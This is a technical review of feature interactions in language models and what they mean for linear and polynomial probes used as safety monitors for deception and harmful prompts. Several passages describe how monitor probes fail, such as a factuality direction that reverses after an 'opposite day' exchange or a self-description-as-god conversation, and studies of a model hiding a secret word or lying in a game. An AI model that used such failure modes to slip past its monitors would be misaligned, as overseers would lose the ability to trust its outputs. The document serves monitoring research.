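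How much joint features mislead a probe depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. More capable models had more consistent truth directions. This fits Shah's view that the basic feature tends to dominate, at least in better models.

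A developer with labelled examples from several settings can measure the problem directly. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, borrow two measures from neuroscience: how parallel a feature's direction stays across conditions, and how well a probe does on conditions left out of its training. Their models had to infer from a single error that the rules of a word game had been reversed. Fine-tuning on sequences from the game made the directions about 33% more parallel and improved the probes' transfer by about 13%, so training can shrink the joint part.

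Directions chosen for their effect on the output seem to vary even more. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that the direction that most promotes words related to a concept kept only 10–40% of its alignment in another context. But a direction that changes the output may not be the best one for a probe to read, so these figures don't give a value of $\alpha$.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes/no science questions, each filled in once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, with no preceding text. When they added a short opening exchange in which the user declares it opposite day and the model gives two reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. In the worked example, this reversal would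 need an $\alpha$ above 1.

They suggest that the direction may have tracked the answer the model treats as appropriate to give. That answer is true on ordinary days and false on opposite day, so it is the XOR of truth and opposite day, which is very useful for a model to compute. The result favours the explanation based on useful joint features, but it doesn't show where the useless ones come from.

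Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the training data, the remedy the worked example suggests. The new direction worked on opposite day, but it still reversed when they replayed one conversation in which a model comes to claim consciousness and another in which it comes to describe itself as a god. Scores reversed only for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, so a developer who tested the probe on those mid-conversation would have missed the reversal.

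## Measuring interactions between features by intervention

Marks's probes showed that a model's activations contain joint features, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses them. Researchers therefore change features inside a model and measure how its output changes. If the effect of changing two features together differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone, the features interact somewhere in the layers that follow.

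### One interaction from four outputs

Suppose one SAE feature is active when a request concerns a dangerous pathogen, and another when it asks for instructions. We run the model four times on a request with both features, removing neither, one, the other, or both. Each time we record a refusal score, which is the model's logit for starting a refusal minus its logit for starting to comply. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability.)

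| | Instructions feature kept | Instructions feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen feature kept | 5 | 1 |
| Pathogen feature removed | 2 | 0 |

The score is 0 with neither feature, 1 with the pathogen feature alone, and 2 with the instructions feature alone. Without an interaction, the score with both would be 3, but it is 5, so the interaction is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2. Fumagalli and colleagues give the same definition in game-theoretic terms, as what two players add jointly minus what each adds alone.

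If the four versions are equally common, the variance of the score is 3.5. The interaction contributes (2/4)² = 0.25, or 7% of the variance, and the main effects contribute the rest.

Many experiments remove features from the intact model and measure how far the score drops, which reverses the sign of the interaction. Removing the pathogen feature lowers the score by 3 and removing the instructions feature lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by only 5, which is 2 less than the sum. Features that reinforce each other when added therefore look redundant when removed. An AND is the extreme case, because removing either feature has the full effect and removing the other as well changes nothing. Backups show the opposite pattern, because either feature is enough by itself and only removing both has an effect.

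*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences where the model must work out who receives something. Removing eleven heads together lowered the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, while the effects of removing each one alone added up to only 0.67. Removing heads one at a time understated the importance of the main heads because backup heads compensated for their loss.

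*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the reverse in a biology model. Removing three features at once had a smaller effect than the sum of the single effects in 94.1% of measurements, and a larger one in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the model has no AND gates, meaning logic gates that need several of these features at once. But an AND gate would produce this same pattern, so the result is better evidence against backup features than against AND gates.

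A model can also learn a joint rule without representing it as a pure interaction. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted invented words in the training data of a text classifier, including two that determined the label only when both appeared. In the trained classifier, each word alone raised the log-odds of that label by a median of 2.4, and the interaction term was about 17. Despite the much larger interaction, a weighted sum of the two words would still rank texts with both above texts with only one.

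### Removing subsets of 16 features

The most direct study of interactions between SAE features extends the four-output comparison to 16 features. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, take the 16 features that are most active at one layer and token position of a prompt. Each feature adds its strength multiplied by its direction to the activation. They subtract the contributions of a random subset and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features gives the original activation. They then run the remaining layers and record one number, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one.

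Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues sample 384 per prompt, keeping each feature with probability 1/2. They fit two models to 256 of the subsets and test them on the other 128. The first is a constant plus one effect per feature. The second adds a term for each of the 120 pairs, for a total of 137 coefficients.

Their additivity residual is the share of the output's variance that the best sum of single effects leaves unexplained:

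$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_a E\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\,[g(S)]}.$$

Here $g(S)$ is the output when the features in subset $S$ are kept, and $a$ ranges over all additive functions. A residual of 0.05 means that single effects explain 95% of the variance. $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is the same quantity when $a$ may also include pair terms.

The variables here are 16 on/off switches set by independent coin flips, so functional ANOVA applies exactly. Ma and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ equals the share of variance due to interactions of every order. The share due to pairs is

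$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 - \mathrm{SAR}_2 = \frac{1}{16V}\sum_{i<j}\big(E[\Delta_{ij}]\big)^2,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the output and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the four-output difference for features $i$ and $j$, averaged over which other features are kept. (The 16 comes from the coin flips, not from the number of features.) In the refusal example this gives 2²/(16 × 3.5), the same 7% as before. The averaging can hide a strong interaction. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is +2 when a third feature is present and −2 when it is absent, the pair term is zero and the variation counts as a three-way interaction.

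Using switches avoids the problem of correlated activation entries, but it produces activations that no text would, with about half of the strongest features missing. The size of the change also affects the result. When Ma and colleagues subtracted half of each contribution instead of all of it, the residual fell in eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports a much larger difference in a DNA model, where an interaction between components was 2.01 when the researchers removed them completely and 0.05 when they partly suppressed them. Almost any smooth function looks additive if the changes are small enough, so a measured interaction depends on the intervention as well as the model.

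### Small residuals, and how they depend on the directions

Ma and colleagues tested six behaviours: copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object and a greater-than comparison. At one fairly late layer in each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so single effects explained about 92% to 98.5% of the variance.

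The median residual was above zero in all 57 settings tested, which covered more layers and four smaller models. Almost any non-linearity in the later layers makes the residual positive, so its size is more informative than its sign. The residual was usually larger in early layers. For name copying in Mistral, it was 0.18 at layer 8 and 0.02 at layer 24. Part of this decline reflects how few layers remain after layer 24, since arbitrary directions showed a similar trend.

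To test whether the SAE's directions matter, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with rotated ones that span the same subspace and have the same sum. The SAE's own directions had a lower median residual than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, though the gap varied widely.

| Model and behaviour | Residual, SAE directions | Residual, rotated directions |
|---|---|---|
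| Mistral 7B, subject–verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, greater-than comparison | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma 3 4B, factual recall | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| Mistral 7B, greater-than comparison | 0.065 | 0.066 |

These measurements show, in a real model, the dependence on coordinates that the mathematics predicts. They are also some evidence that SAE directions are closer than arbitrary ones to the units that later layers process separately. However, in a comparison of six SAEs for one model, reconstruction error hardly predicted how often the additive model was wrong about a combination of features, while the additivity residual predicted this moderately well.

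Adding pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between the predicted and measured outputs of the test subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The average shortfall from using the fitted model to choose the subset with the highest output fell from 2.7% of the output's range to 0.5%. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse results every time, so the improvement didn't come just from having more coefficients.

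Interactions were far larger in a test of steering, which means adding directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of the directions. The directions' individual effects left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

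The choice of output is probably part of the reason. A question counts as correct only if the right option has the highest logit, so two directions can together change an answer that neither changes alone, even if their effects on the logits are additive. Directions added at early layers also change the activations that later directions are added to.

The benefit of pair terms varied by subject. The rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry, but it fell in four of the 14 subjects, including law, where it went from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so some of this variation is probably noise, which a model with 137 coefficients can easily fit.

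### Why the residual says little about a linear probe

One of Ma and colleagues' controls shows the limit of these results for monitoring. When they replaced the model's output with a linear readout of the altered activation, the residual fell to zero apart from rounding error. A linear probe is also a linear readout, so its score has a residual of zero at the layer it reads, however accurate the probe is.

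All of the measured interaction therefore arises in the layers after the intervention. We can't tell from its size, or from the size of any other effect on the model's later output, whether a linear probe can predict the label a monitor needs, such as "this statement is a lie".

The results are more relevant if the monitor predicts the model's own next step, such as whether it will refuse. Ma and colleagues prove that the ordering error of the best additive model is at most $\mathrm{SAR}_1$. This error is the weighted share of pairs of subsets that the additive model puts in the wrong order, with the most weight on pairs whose outputs differ most. A residual of 0.05 therefore guarantees that the additive model rarely misorders subsets with very different outputs. But the guarantee applies to altered versions of a single prompt, with effects fitted to that prompt, whereas a monitor has to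 use the same weights for every prompt. None of the six behaviours involves deception or harm.

### Shapley interaction indices

The additivity residual gives one number for all interactions, while Shapley interaction indices give a number for each group of features. These indices extend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when the feature is added to a group of other features, with every group size given equal weight.

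In the refusal example, the pathogen feature adds 1 to the score alone and 3 when the instructions feature is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The instructions feature adds 2 alone and 4 when the pathogen feature is already present, so its value is 3. The two values sum to the full score of 5 only because each includes half of the interaction, so they don't show the interaction separately.

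*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes how later indices separated out the interaction. The first, from 1999, gives the pair its own number but no longer requires the numbers to add up to the output. For the refusal example it gives 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 7. The Shapley–Taylor index of 2019 restored that requirement and gives 1, 2 and 2. With only two features, the Shapley–Taylor values are the single effects and the four-output difference. With more features, the indices divide three-way and larger interactions differently.

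Shapley weighting gives more weight to very small and very large groups, which makes the on/off switches correlated. Ma and colleagues point out that squared coefficients then no longer add up to shares of the variance. An index is better for finding which features interact, and the residual for measuring how much.

The main obstacle is the number of model runs. Computing an index exactly requires the output for every subset of features, which takes about a million runs for 20 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of one earlier framework at about 20 features. An algorithm called *SPEX* (2025) can handle around 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for those. *ProxySPEX* reports that *SPEX* still needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100.

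ProxySPEX reduces this about tenfold. It masks random parts of an input, records the model's outputs and trains a series of small decision trees to predict them. It then extracts the interactions from the trees without running the language model again. On reviews, questions and captioned images, it predicted the model's outputs about 15–25% better than an additive explanation did. Butler and colleagues also applied it to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B and found that interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers.

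The method works because interactions among many features tend to come with interactions among fewer of them. If three words interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. For the strongest terms, on average over 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one feature were also among the strongest. This suggests that XORs are uncommon among a model's strongest interactions, because an XOR of two features that are each present half the time has no single-feature effects. The percentage overstates the evidence, however, because the average includes single features. Dropping the only feature leaves the constant term, so single features count as 100% whenever the constant is among the strongest terms.

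### Grids and oblique projections

In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) estimate the whole shape of an interaction instead of a single number. They divide each input variable into bins and fit a table of effects for each variable and each pair of variables to the model's predictions. They centre the pair tables so that every row and column averages zero, which moves any main effect out of the interaction. The centred tables show where two variables reinforce or cancel each other.

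The fit needs only the model's predictions, but the number of table cells grows quickly with the number of features. With five bins per feature, the pairwise tables for 16 features have 3,000 cells, while those for an activation with 4,096 entries would have about 210 million. The centring also gives every cell equal weight, however rare that combination is in the data. Kim and colleagues recommend the method for tabular scientific and engineering data, and present their tests on text and images as showing its limits.

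In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) use the fact that a network's last layer is usually linear to separate the effect of a single input feature from everything else. They run the network with that feature active and the others at a baseline, and record the second-to-last layer over many examples. This shows which patterns of predictions the feature can produce by itself. They then repeat the process with that feature at its baseline and all the others active.

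An ordinary projection onto the first set of patterns would also include anything the two sets share, so features with overlapping effects would be credited with the same part of the prediction. An oblique projection removes everything the other features could have produced. The part of the prediction that no single feature can account for goes into an interaction residual.

The method takes little compute once the projections are set up, since each new input needs one run of the network and one weighted sum per feature. On an artificial problem with known single effects, it scored 0.989 for recovering them, compared with 0.966 for a Shapley method. But it combines all interactions into a single residual term, which can also contain effects that aren't interactions. If two features can produce exactly the same patterns, each projection is zero and their whole effect goes into the residual,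 even if it is purely additive. Caicedo and colleagues tested the method on tables and images but not on language models.

### Products inside the autoencoder

Polynomial SAEs look for interactions in a different place, in how features build up an activation. In an ordinary SAE, "star" and "coffee" contribute the same two directions whether the text is about Starbucks or about an astronomer's breakfast. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of feature strengths to the reconstruction:

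$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j d_{ij} + \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k d_{ijk}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $d_{ij}$ is an extra direction that appears only when features $i$ and $j$ are active together.

The SAEs have 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs, too many to give each an independent direction. The method instead computes a small number of weighted sums of the feature strengths, such as 64, and squares them. Squaring $z_1 + z_2$ produces the term $2z_1z_2$, so these squares cover all pairs at once. Each square has one learned direction, and each pair's direction is a mixture of these. For GPT-2 Small, this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

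The learned interactions reflected more than which features often appear together. Their strength had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two features were active at once, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary covariance of SAE features. A language model judged 12% of a sample of 70,000 pairs to be a clear match for the combined concept.

Koromilas and colleagues also report that classifiers using a single feature improved by about 8 points of F1 on average, over four models and three types of SAE. The gain apparently arises because including products in the reconstruction makes the single features more specialised. The classifiers don't read the products themselves, since the encoder that computes the feature strengths has none. The advantage often shrinks when the classifier can use five features instead of one. For one type of SAE on GPT-2 Small, it drops from 10.8 points to 2.4. For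 the same type on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested, the ordinary SAE scores 7 points higher when five features are used.

Their steering experiment has a similar limitation. They added the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations. Adding "Canada" and "oil", for example, made the model more likely to mention the Keystone pipeline. Steering worked better with their features than with an ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts. But they added only the single-feature directions, $d_i + d_j$, so the experiment doesn't test the product direction $d_{ij}$.

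A strong product term suggests that a linear probe could detect the combination of the two features. It also suggests that the combination could mislead a probe for one of them, as in the example of the deception probe trained only on chats. A polynomial SAE could help find such cases before deployment, though Koromilas and colleagues did not test it for this.

### Applications to deception and harm

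Researchers studying deception have changed several features at once, but have not made the measurements needed to calculate an interaction. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3 4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked for it. They identified features with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer computes from its input. Suppressing two features, labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had previously hidden the word. Suppressing other pairs of deception-related features had this effect on 45.8% of such prompts on average.

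Lim and colleagues present this as a feature interaction that is not visible when features are examined alone. But they don't report the effect of suppressing each feature separately. If suppressing either one were enough to reveal the word every time, suppressing the other as well would add nothing. The task is also a mild form of deception, because the model withholds a word on explicit instructions and doesn't have to state anything false.

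*The Secret Agenda* (2025) studied lying in a game where players hide their allegiance. Suppressing three SAE features as far as possible occasionally stopped the model from lying, but it also made the text much less coherent. That makes it hard to tell whether the suppression affected deception specifically or damaged the model more generally.

Work on harmful combinations of images and text comes closer to measuring an interaction. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, studied implicit toxicity, where an image and a text are each harmless but harmful together. They ran two models on the image and text together, on the image alone and on the text alone, and combined the activations:

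$$r = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{text}} + \mu.$$

This is the four-output difference applied to a whole activation. The fourth term should be the activation with neither image nor text, but they used $\mu$, the average activation on harmless image–text pairs. This makes no difference for a probe, because either choice shifts every example by the same amount. It does affect their ranking of SAE features by interaction size, which may be one reason the ranking was a poor guide to which features would change the prediction.

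They trained small neural networks to classify examples as harmless, openly toxic or implicitly toxic, using either the ordinary activation or $r$.

| Model | Activation used | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new groups of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 7B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 33.4% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | Interaction $r$ | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Interaction $r$ | 63.0% | 64.2% |

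For LlavaGuard, a model trained to judge image safety, the ordinary probe did no better on new groups than guessing would if the three classes were equally common. It had largely learned to respond to the text, since it still gave implicit toxicity an average probability of 0.87 with the image removed. The probe on $r$ gave 0.86 with both the image and the text, and 0.02 without the image.

The ordinary probe failed on new groups because it had learned a shortcut. It was already non-linear, so the failure was not caused by being limited to a weighted sum. Subtracting the activations for each part of the input alone removed the shortcut, but this requires three runs of the model per input instead of one.

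The output of Qwen's ordinary probe also barely depended on the image, with an average probability of 0.81 for the full input and 0.82 for the text alone, yet the probe remained accurate on new groups. The text was apparently a reliable clue throughout that dataset, so high accuracy on new groups did not show that the probe had detected the harmful combination. Park and colleagues didn't train linear probes, so it is unknown whether a weighted sum of the entries of $r$ would have worked as well for LlavaGuard as the neural network did.

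## Linear and polynomial probes compared on harmful content

If detecting harmful requests depends on interactions, a probe that can multiply activation entries should do better than a linear probe trained on the same activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on four language models. The polynomial probe had a higher F1 for every model, but by less than 3 points, and some of that gain disappears if the linear probe uses a better layer.

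### How the polynomial probe works

They call the probe a truncated polynomial classifier. In full, its score is

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_ix_j + \sum_{i,j,k} w_{ijk}\,x_ix_jx_k + \dots$$

The constant $b$ and the weights $w_i$ make up an ordinary linear probe. The later terms give a weight to every product of two entries, then of three, and so on. "Truncated" means an operator can stop after any degree and use the sum so far as the score.

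Activations from Gemma 3 27B have 5,376 entries, so the quadratic term alone would need about 29 million weights, and the fifth-degree term about $4.5 \times 10^{18}$. The probe therefore uses a low-rank form:

$$s_n(x) = b + w\cdot x + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot x)^k.$$

For each degree $k$, the probe learns $R$ directions $u_{k,r}$ (the number $R$ is the rank). It projects the activation onto each direction, raises the result to the power $k$ and multiplies it by a learned weight $\lambda_{k,r}$. As in the polynomial SAEs, one direction supplies weights for all the products at once. With two entries, $u = (1, 2)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the quadratic term is

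$$0.5\,(x_1 + 2x_2)^2 = 0.5x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2.$$

At rank 64, each extra degree adds 344,128 parameters to the probe for Gemma. The degree-5 probe has 1,381,889 parameters, about 0.005% as many as Gemma.

Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial probe one degree at a time. They fit the linear part with logistic regression and freeze it, then train the quadratic term so that the total score fits the labels as well as possible, freeze that too, and move on to the cubic term. Every truncation is therefore a working classifier, and the first is the ordinary linear probe. When they trained all the terms together instead, the truncated versions were unreliable. Training in order also makes the comparison easier to interpret, because the later terms can only help by fitting something that the linear probe missed.

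### Computing the higher terms only when needed

The probe can also run as a cascade. It converts the linear score to a probability and stops if this is below a cutoff $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. In an invented example from the paper, "How do I make a bomb?" scores −0.12 after the linear term, 0.62 after the quadratic term and 1.39 after the higher ones, which correspond to probabilities of 0.47, 0.65 and 0.80. With $\tau = 0.2$, the cascade would continue past the first two and stop at the third, which is just above 0.8. With $\tau = 0.5$ it always stops at the linear probe, and with $\tau = 0$ it always computes every term.

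With fairly high values of $\tau$, the cascade often matched the F1 of the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters than the linear probe. The increase is slight only relative to the full polynomial, since the quadratic term alone uses 64 times as many parameters as the linear probe. If 2% of prompts went on to the quadratic term, the average number of parameters used per prompt would more than double, though it would still be under 1% of the full polynomial's. The cascade also saves little time in absolute terms. Even the full polynomial took about 0.3 milliseconds or less for a batch of 1,024 prompts, which is very little for an operator already running a 27-billion-parameter model.

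A cascade can't correct a confident mistake by its first stage, because the prompt never reaches the higher terms. A linear probe that has learned the wrong signal may make such mistakes on new data. If the label is an XOR of two common features, however, the linear probe's probability stays near one half, so the prompt goes on to the quadratic term, as it should.

### The experiment and its main results

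The four models were the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, and two models without chat training, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each prompt, Oldfield and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens at one layer. They tried two layers per model and reported results for the one with the higher F1 on validation data, a random 20% held out from the training set. They trained every probe five times with different random seeds.

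The main dataset, WildGuardMix, has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,725 test prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to get past safety measures. The second, BeaverTails, has about 364,000 question-and-answer pairs. Only the first version of the paper (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the BeaverTails scores.

The table gives F1 scores on the test sets as percentages. The bilinear probe has only a quadratic term, a sum of squared projections. The neural network has one hidden layer, and the early-exit network has several, with a classifier after each. Both networks have about as many parameters as the polynomial probe.

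| Dataset and model | Linear | Bilinear | Neural network | Early-exit network | Polynomial | Polynomial minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, Gemma | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.39 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| WildGuardMix, Qwen | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.24 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| WildGuardMix, gpt-oss | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 87.31 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| WildGuardMix, Llama | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 83.84 | 84.48 | 1.24 |
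| BeaverTails, Gemma | 82.28 | 82.97 | 82.89 | 83.13 | 83.08 | 0.80 |
| BeaverTails, Qwen | 80.21 | 82.98 | 82.96 | 82.92 | 83.00 | 2.79 |
| BeaverTails, gpt-oss | 80.86 | 82.91 | 82.83 | 83.14 | 82.91 | 2.05 |
| BeaverTails, Llama | 80.84 | 82.92 | 83.01 | 83.12 | 83.05 | 2.21 |

The average gain is 0.9 points on WildGuardMix and 2.0 on BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, the bilinear probe comes within 0.13 points of the polynomial, so the degrees above two add almost nothing. The pattern is less regular on WildGuardMix, where the bilinear probe does worse than the linear one for Qwen and better than the polynomial for Llama. Differences this small are hard to interpret on a test set where one percentage point of accuracy is about 17 prompts. Averaging over five seeds reduces the effect of randomness in training, but it doesn't measure how the scores would change with different test prompts.

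### Changing the layer instead of the probe

An appendix reports results for linear and polynomial probes at six layers of three Llama models. The next table uses the layer with the highest validation F1, and that layer was the same for both kinds of probe.

| Model and layer | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 8 | 93.85 | 96.87 | 82.91 | 83.42 |
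| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 12 | 95.52 | 97.25 | 84.62 | 84.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 96.35 | 97.55 | 84.84 | 85.23 |

For Llama 3.2 3B, the main experiment compared the probes only at layers 16 and 20, where the polynomial probe scored more than a point higher. At layer 12 its advantage was only 0.16 points, and the linear probe there scored slightly higher than the polynomial at layer 16. Similarly, at layer 40 of Gemma the polynomial scored 88.50 and the linear probe 86.86, but the linear probe scored 88.03 at layer 32, which makes up most of the difference. We would expect this if some layers already hold the relevant combinations in a linearly readable form.

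The validation gains are larger, at 1.2 to 3.0 points, so the higher terms fit a real pattern in the data. But the validation prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and most of the gain disappears on the test set. Every probe also scores about 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation data, a drop several times larger than any gain from adding polynomial terms. Some of this drop may reflect different labelling or a different share of harmful prompts, since F1 depends on both.

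The validation gain shrinks as the Llama models get larger. Larger models may compute more of the relevant combinations themselves, but their activations also have more entries, which gives a linear probe more inputs.

### Where the 10% figure comes from

Oldfield and colleagues also report that accuracy improved by up to 10% for particular categories of harm. This figure comes from Gemma at layer 40, where the linear probe was weaker. The table shows accuracy at each degree for the three categories that improved most, and for harmless prompts.

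| Category | Degree 1 (linear) | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information about individuals | 69.1% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Social stereotypes and discrimination | 67.1% | 68.4% | 71.1% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Assisting fraud | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Harmless prompts | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed the same, so the probe didn't catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts of every kind. But the samples are small. The percentages are consistent with 81 prompts about private information and 76 about stereotypes, so the two largest gains amount to eight and seven extra prompts. They are also the best results out of 14 categories, eight of which had the same accuracy at degree 5 as at degree 1.

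These categories plausibly depend on combinations of features. Asking for an address is usually harmless if it belongs to a shop and harmful if it belongs to a private person. For private information, six of the eight extra prompts came with the quadratic term, which fits this explanation. But copyright violations also depend on a combination (what the text is and how much of it the user wants), and accuracy on them was 80.6% at every degree.

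### Results on other collections of prompts

The polynomial probe also did better on data from other sources. Oldfield and colleagues took the Gemma probes trained on WildGuardMix at layer 40 and tested them on ToxicChat and an OpenAI moderation dataset without changing the threshold.

| Test set | Probe | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 78.7% | 12.5% | 46.3 |
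| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 82.2% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | Linear | 85.4% | 32.6% | 66.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | Polynomial | 90.0% | 32.0% | 69.0 |

The 11-point gain on ToxicChat is the largest in the paper, partly because only about 7% of the prompts are toxic, so false alarms reduce F1 a lot. If half the prompts had been toxic, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given F1 scores of about 82 for the linear probe and 86 for the polynomial. The improvement is still real, because the polynomial caught more harmful prompts and raised fewer false alarms, while moving the linear probe's threshold could only have improved one of these by worsening the other. On a third set, HarmBench, where all 200 prompts are harmful, the polynomial flagged every prompt and the linear probe flagged 99%.

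The high false-alarm rates have at least two possible causes, and neither is specific to linear probes. *Beyond Linear Probes* attributes them mainly to different standards for what counts as harmful. For example, "Show me some bikini wallpapers" is labeled harmless in ToxicChat, but both the polynomial probe and the early-exit network flagged it. The fixed threshold may also contribute. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, and its probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

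### Crediting pairs of neurons

One advantage of a polynomial over a neural network is that we can calculate exactly how much each pair of activation entries (which the paper calls neurons) added to the score. For two different entries $i$ and $j$, the quadratic term contributes

$$c_{ij} = 2\,x_ix_j\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{2,r}\,u_{2,r,i}\,u_{2,r,j}.$$

In the earlier example with $u = (1, 2)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this gives $2x_1x_2$, which matches the expanded square.

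Oldfield and colleagues applied this to a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb. The linear and quadratic terms together gave a score of 18.11, or a probability of almost exactly 1. The two neuron pairs that raised the score most, 4830 with 2483 and 4830 with 4916, each added 0.005. The pair 4830 with 1960 lowered it by 0.002.

These amounts are tiny. Reaching 18.11 would take more than 3,600 pairs contributing 0.005 each, out of about 14 million pairs. The paper acknowledges that the combinations are dense and hard for people to read. Like any interactions between activation entries, they also depend on the choice of axes. The calculation accurately describes the probe's arithmetic, but it doesn't identify which concepts the model combines. The paper suggests building polynomials from SAE features instead, where a pair might be "pathogen" and "instructions".

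### What the gain can be credited to

A gain from polynomial terms could come from interactions between features or from curvature along single directions, as with the country feature in BlueDot's network. In its low-rank form, the quadratic term is a weighted sum of 64 squared projections.

Curvature alone could produce a gain. BeaverTails distinguishes 14 categories of harm. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each, and a harmful prompt raises one of the projections by 1. Each projection also carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Summing the projections also sums their noise, which gives an AUROC of about 0.74. Summing their squares gives about 0.87, because squaring shrinks small values relative to large ones. This second score contains no products of different projections, so the features don't interact in it.

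With a rank of 1, which allows only one curved direction per degree, the polynomial probe didn't reliably beat the linear probe. Ranks of 32 to 256 all worked about equally well, and raising the maximum degree from 5 to 10 brought little further improvement. The extra signal therefore seems to be spread over several directions, unlike that of the country feature. These results don't show whether the directions correspond to separate features or to combinations of features. One could test this by fitting the probe on named SAE features and comparing a version that has only squares with one that also has products.

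The labels limit how well any of these probes can do on BeaverTails. Each label applies to a question and its answer together, but the probes here classify only the prompt, so Oldfield and colleagues call the labels a noisy proxy. If a question appears once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one, a probe given only the question must misclassify one of them. The scores seem to reflect this limit. All 16 results for non-linear probes on BeaverTails lie between 82.8 and 83.2, even though the four language models are very different. For Gemma at layer 40, the polynomial probe's F1 stayed below 86 even on its training data.

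A much larger probe doesn't score above this ceiling either. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 82.7 on BeaverTails. They list scores of up to 89.9 for language models trained to screen content, and note that the benchmark evaluates the harmfulness of responses.

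The linear probes score 0.8 to 2.8 points below the ceiling for all four models, while four different non-linear designs reach it. This is arguably the clearest sign in these experiments that a weighted sum misses something, but it comes from labels that only partly measure what a prompt monitor is supposed to detect.

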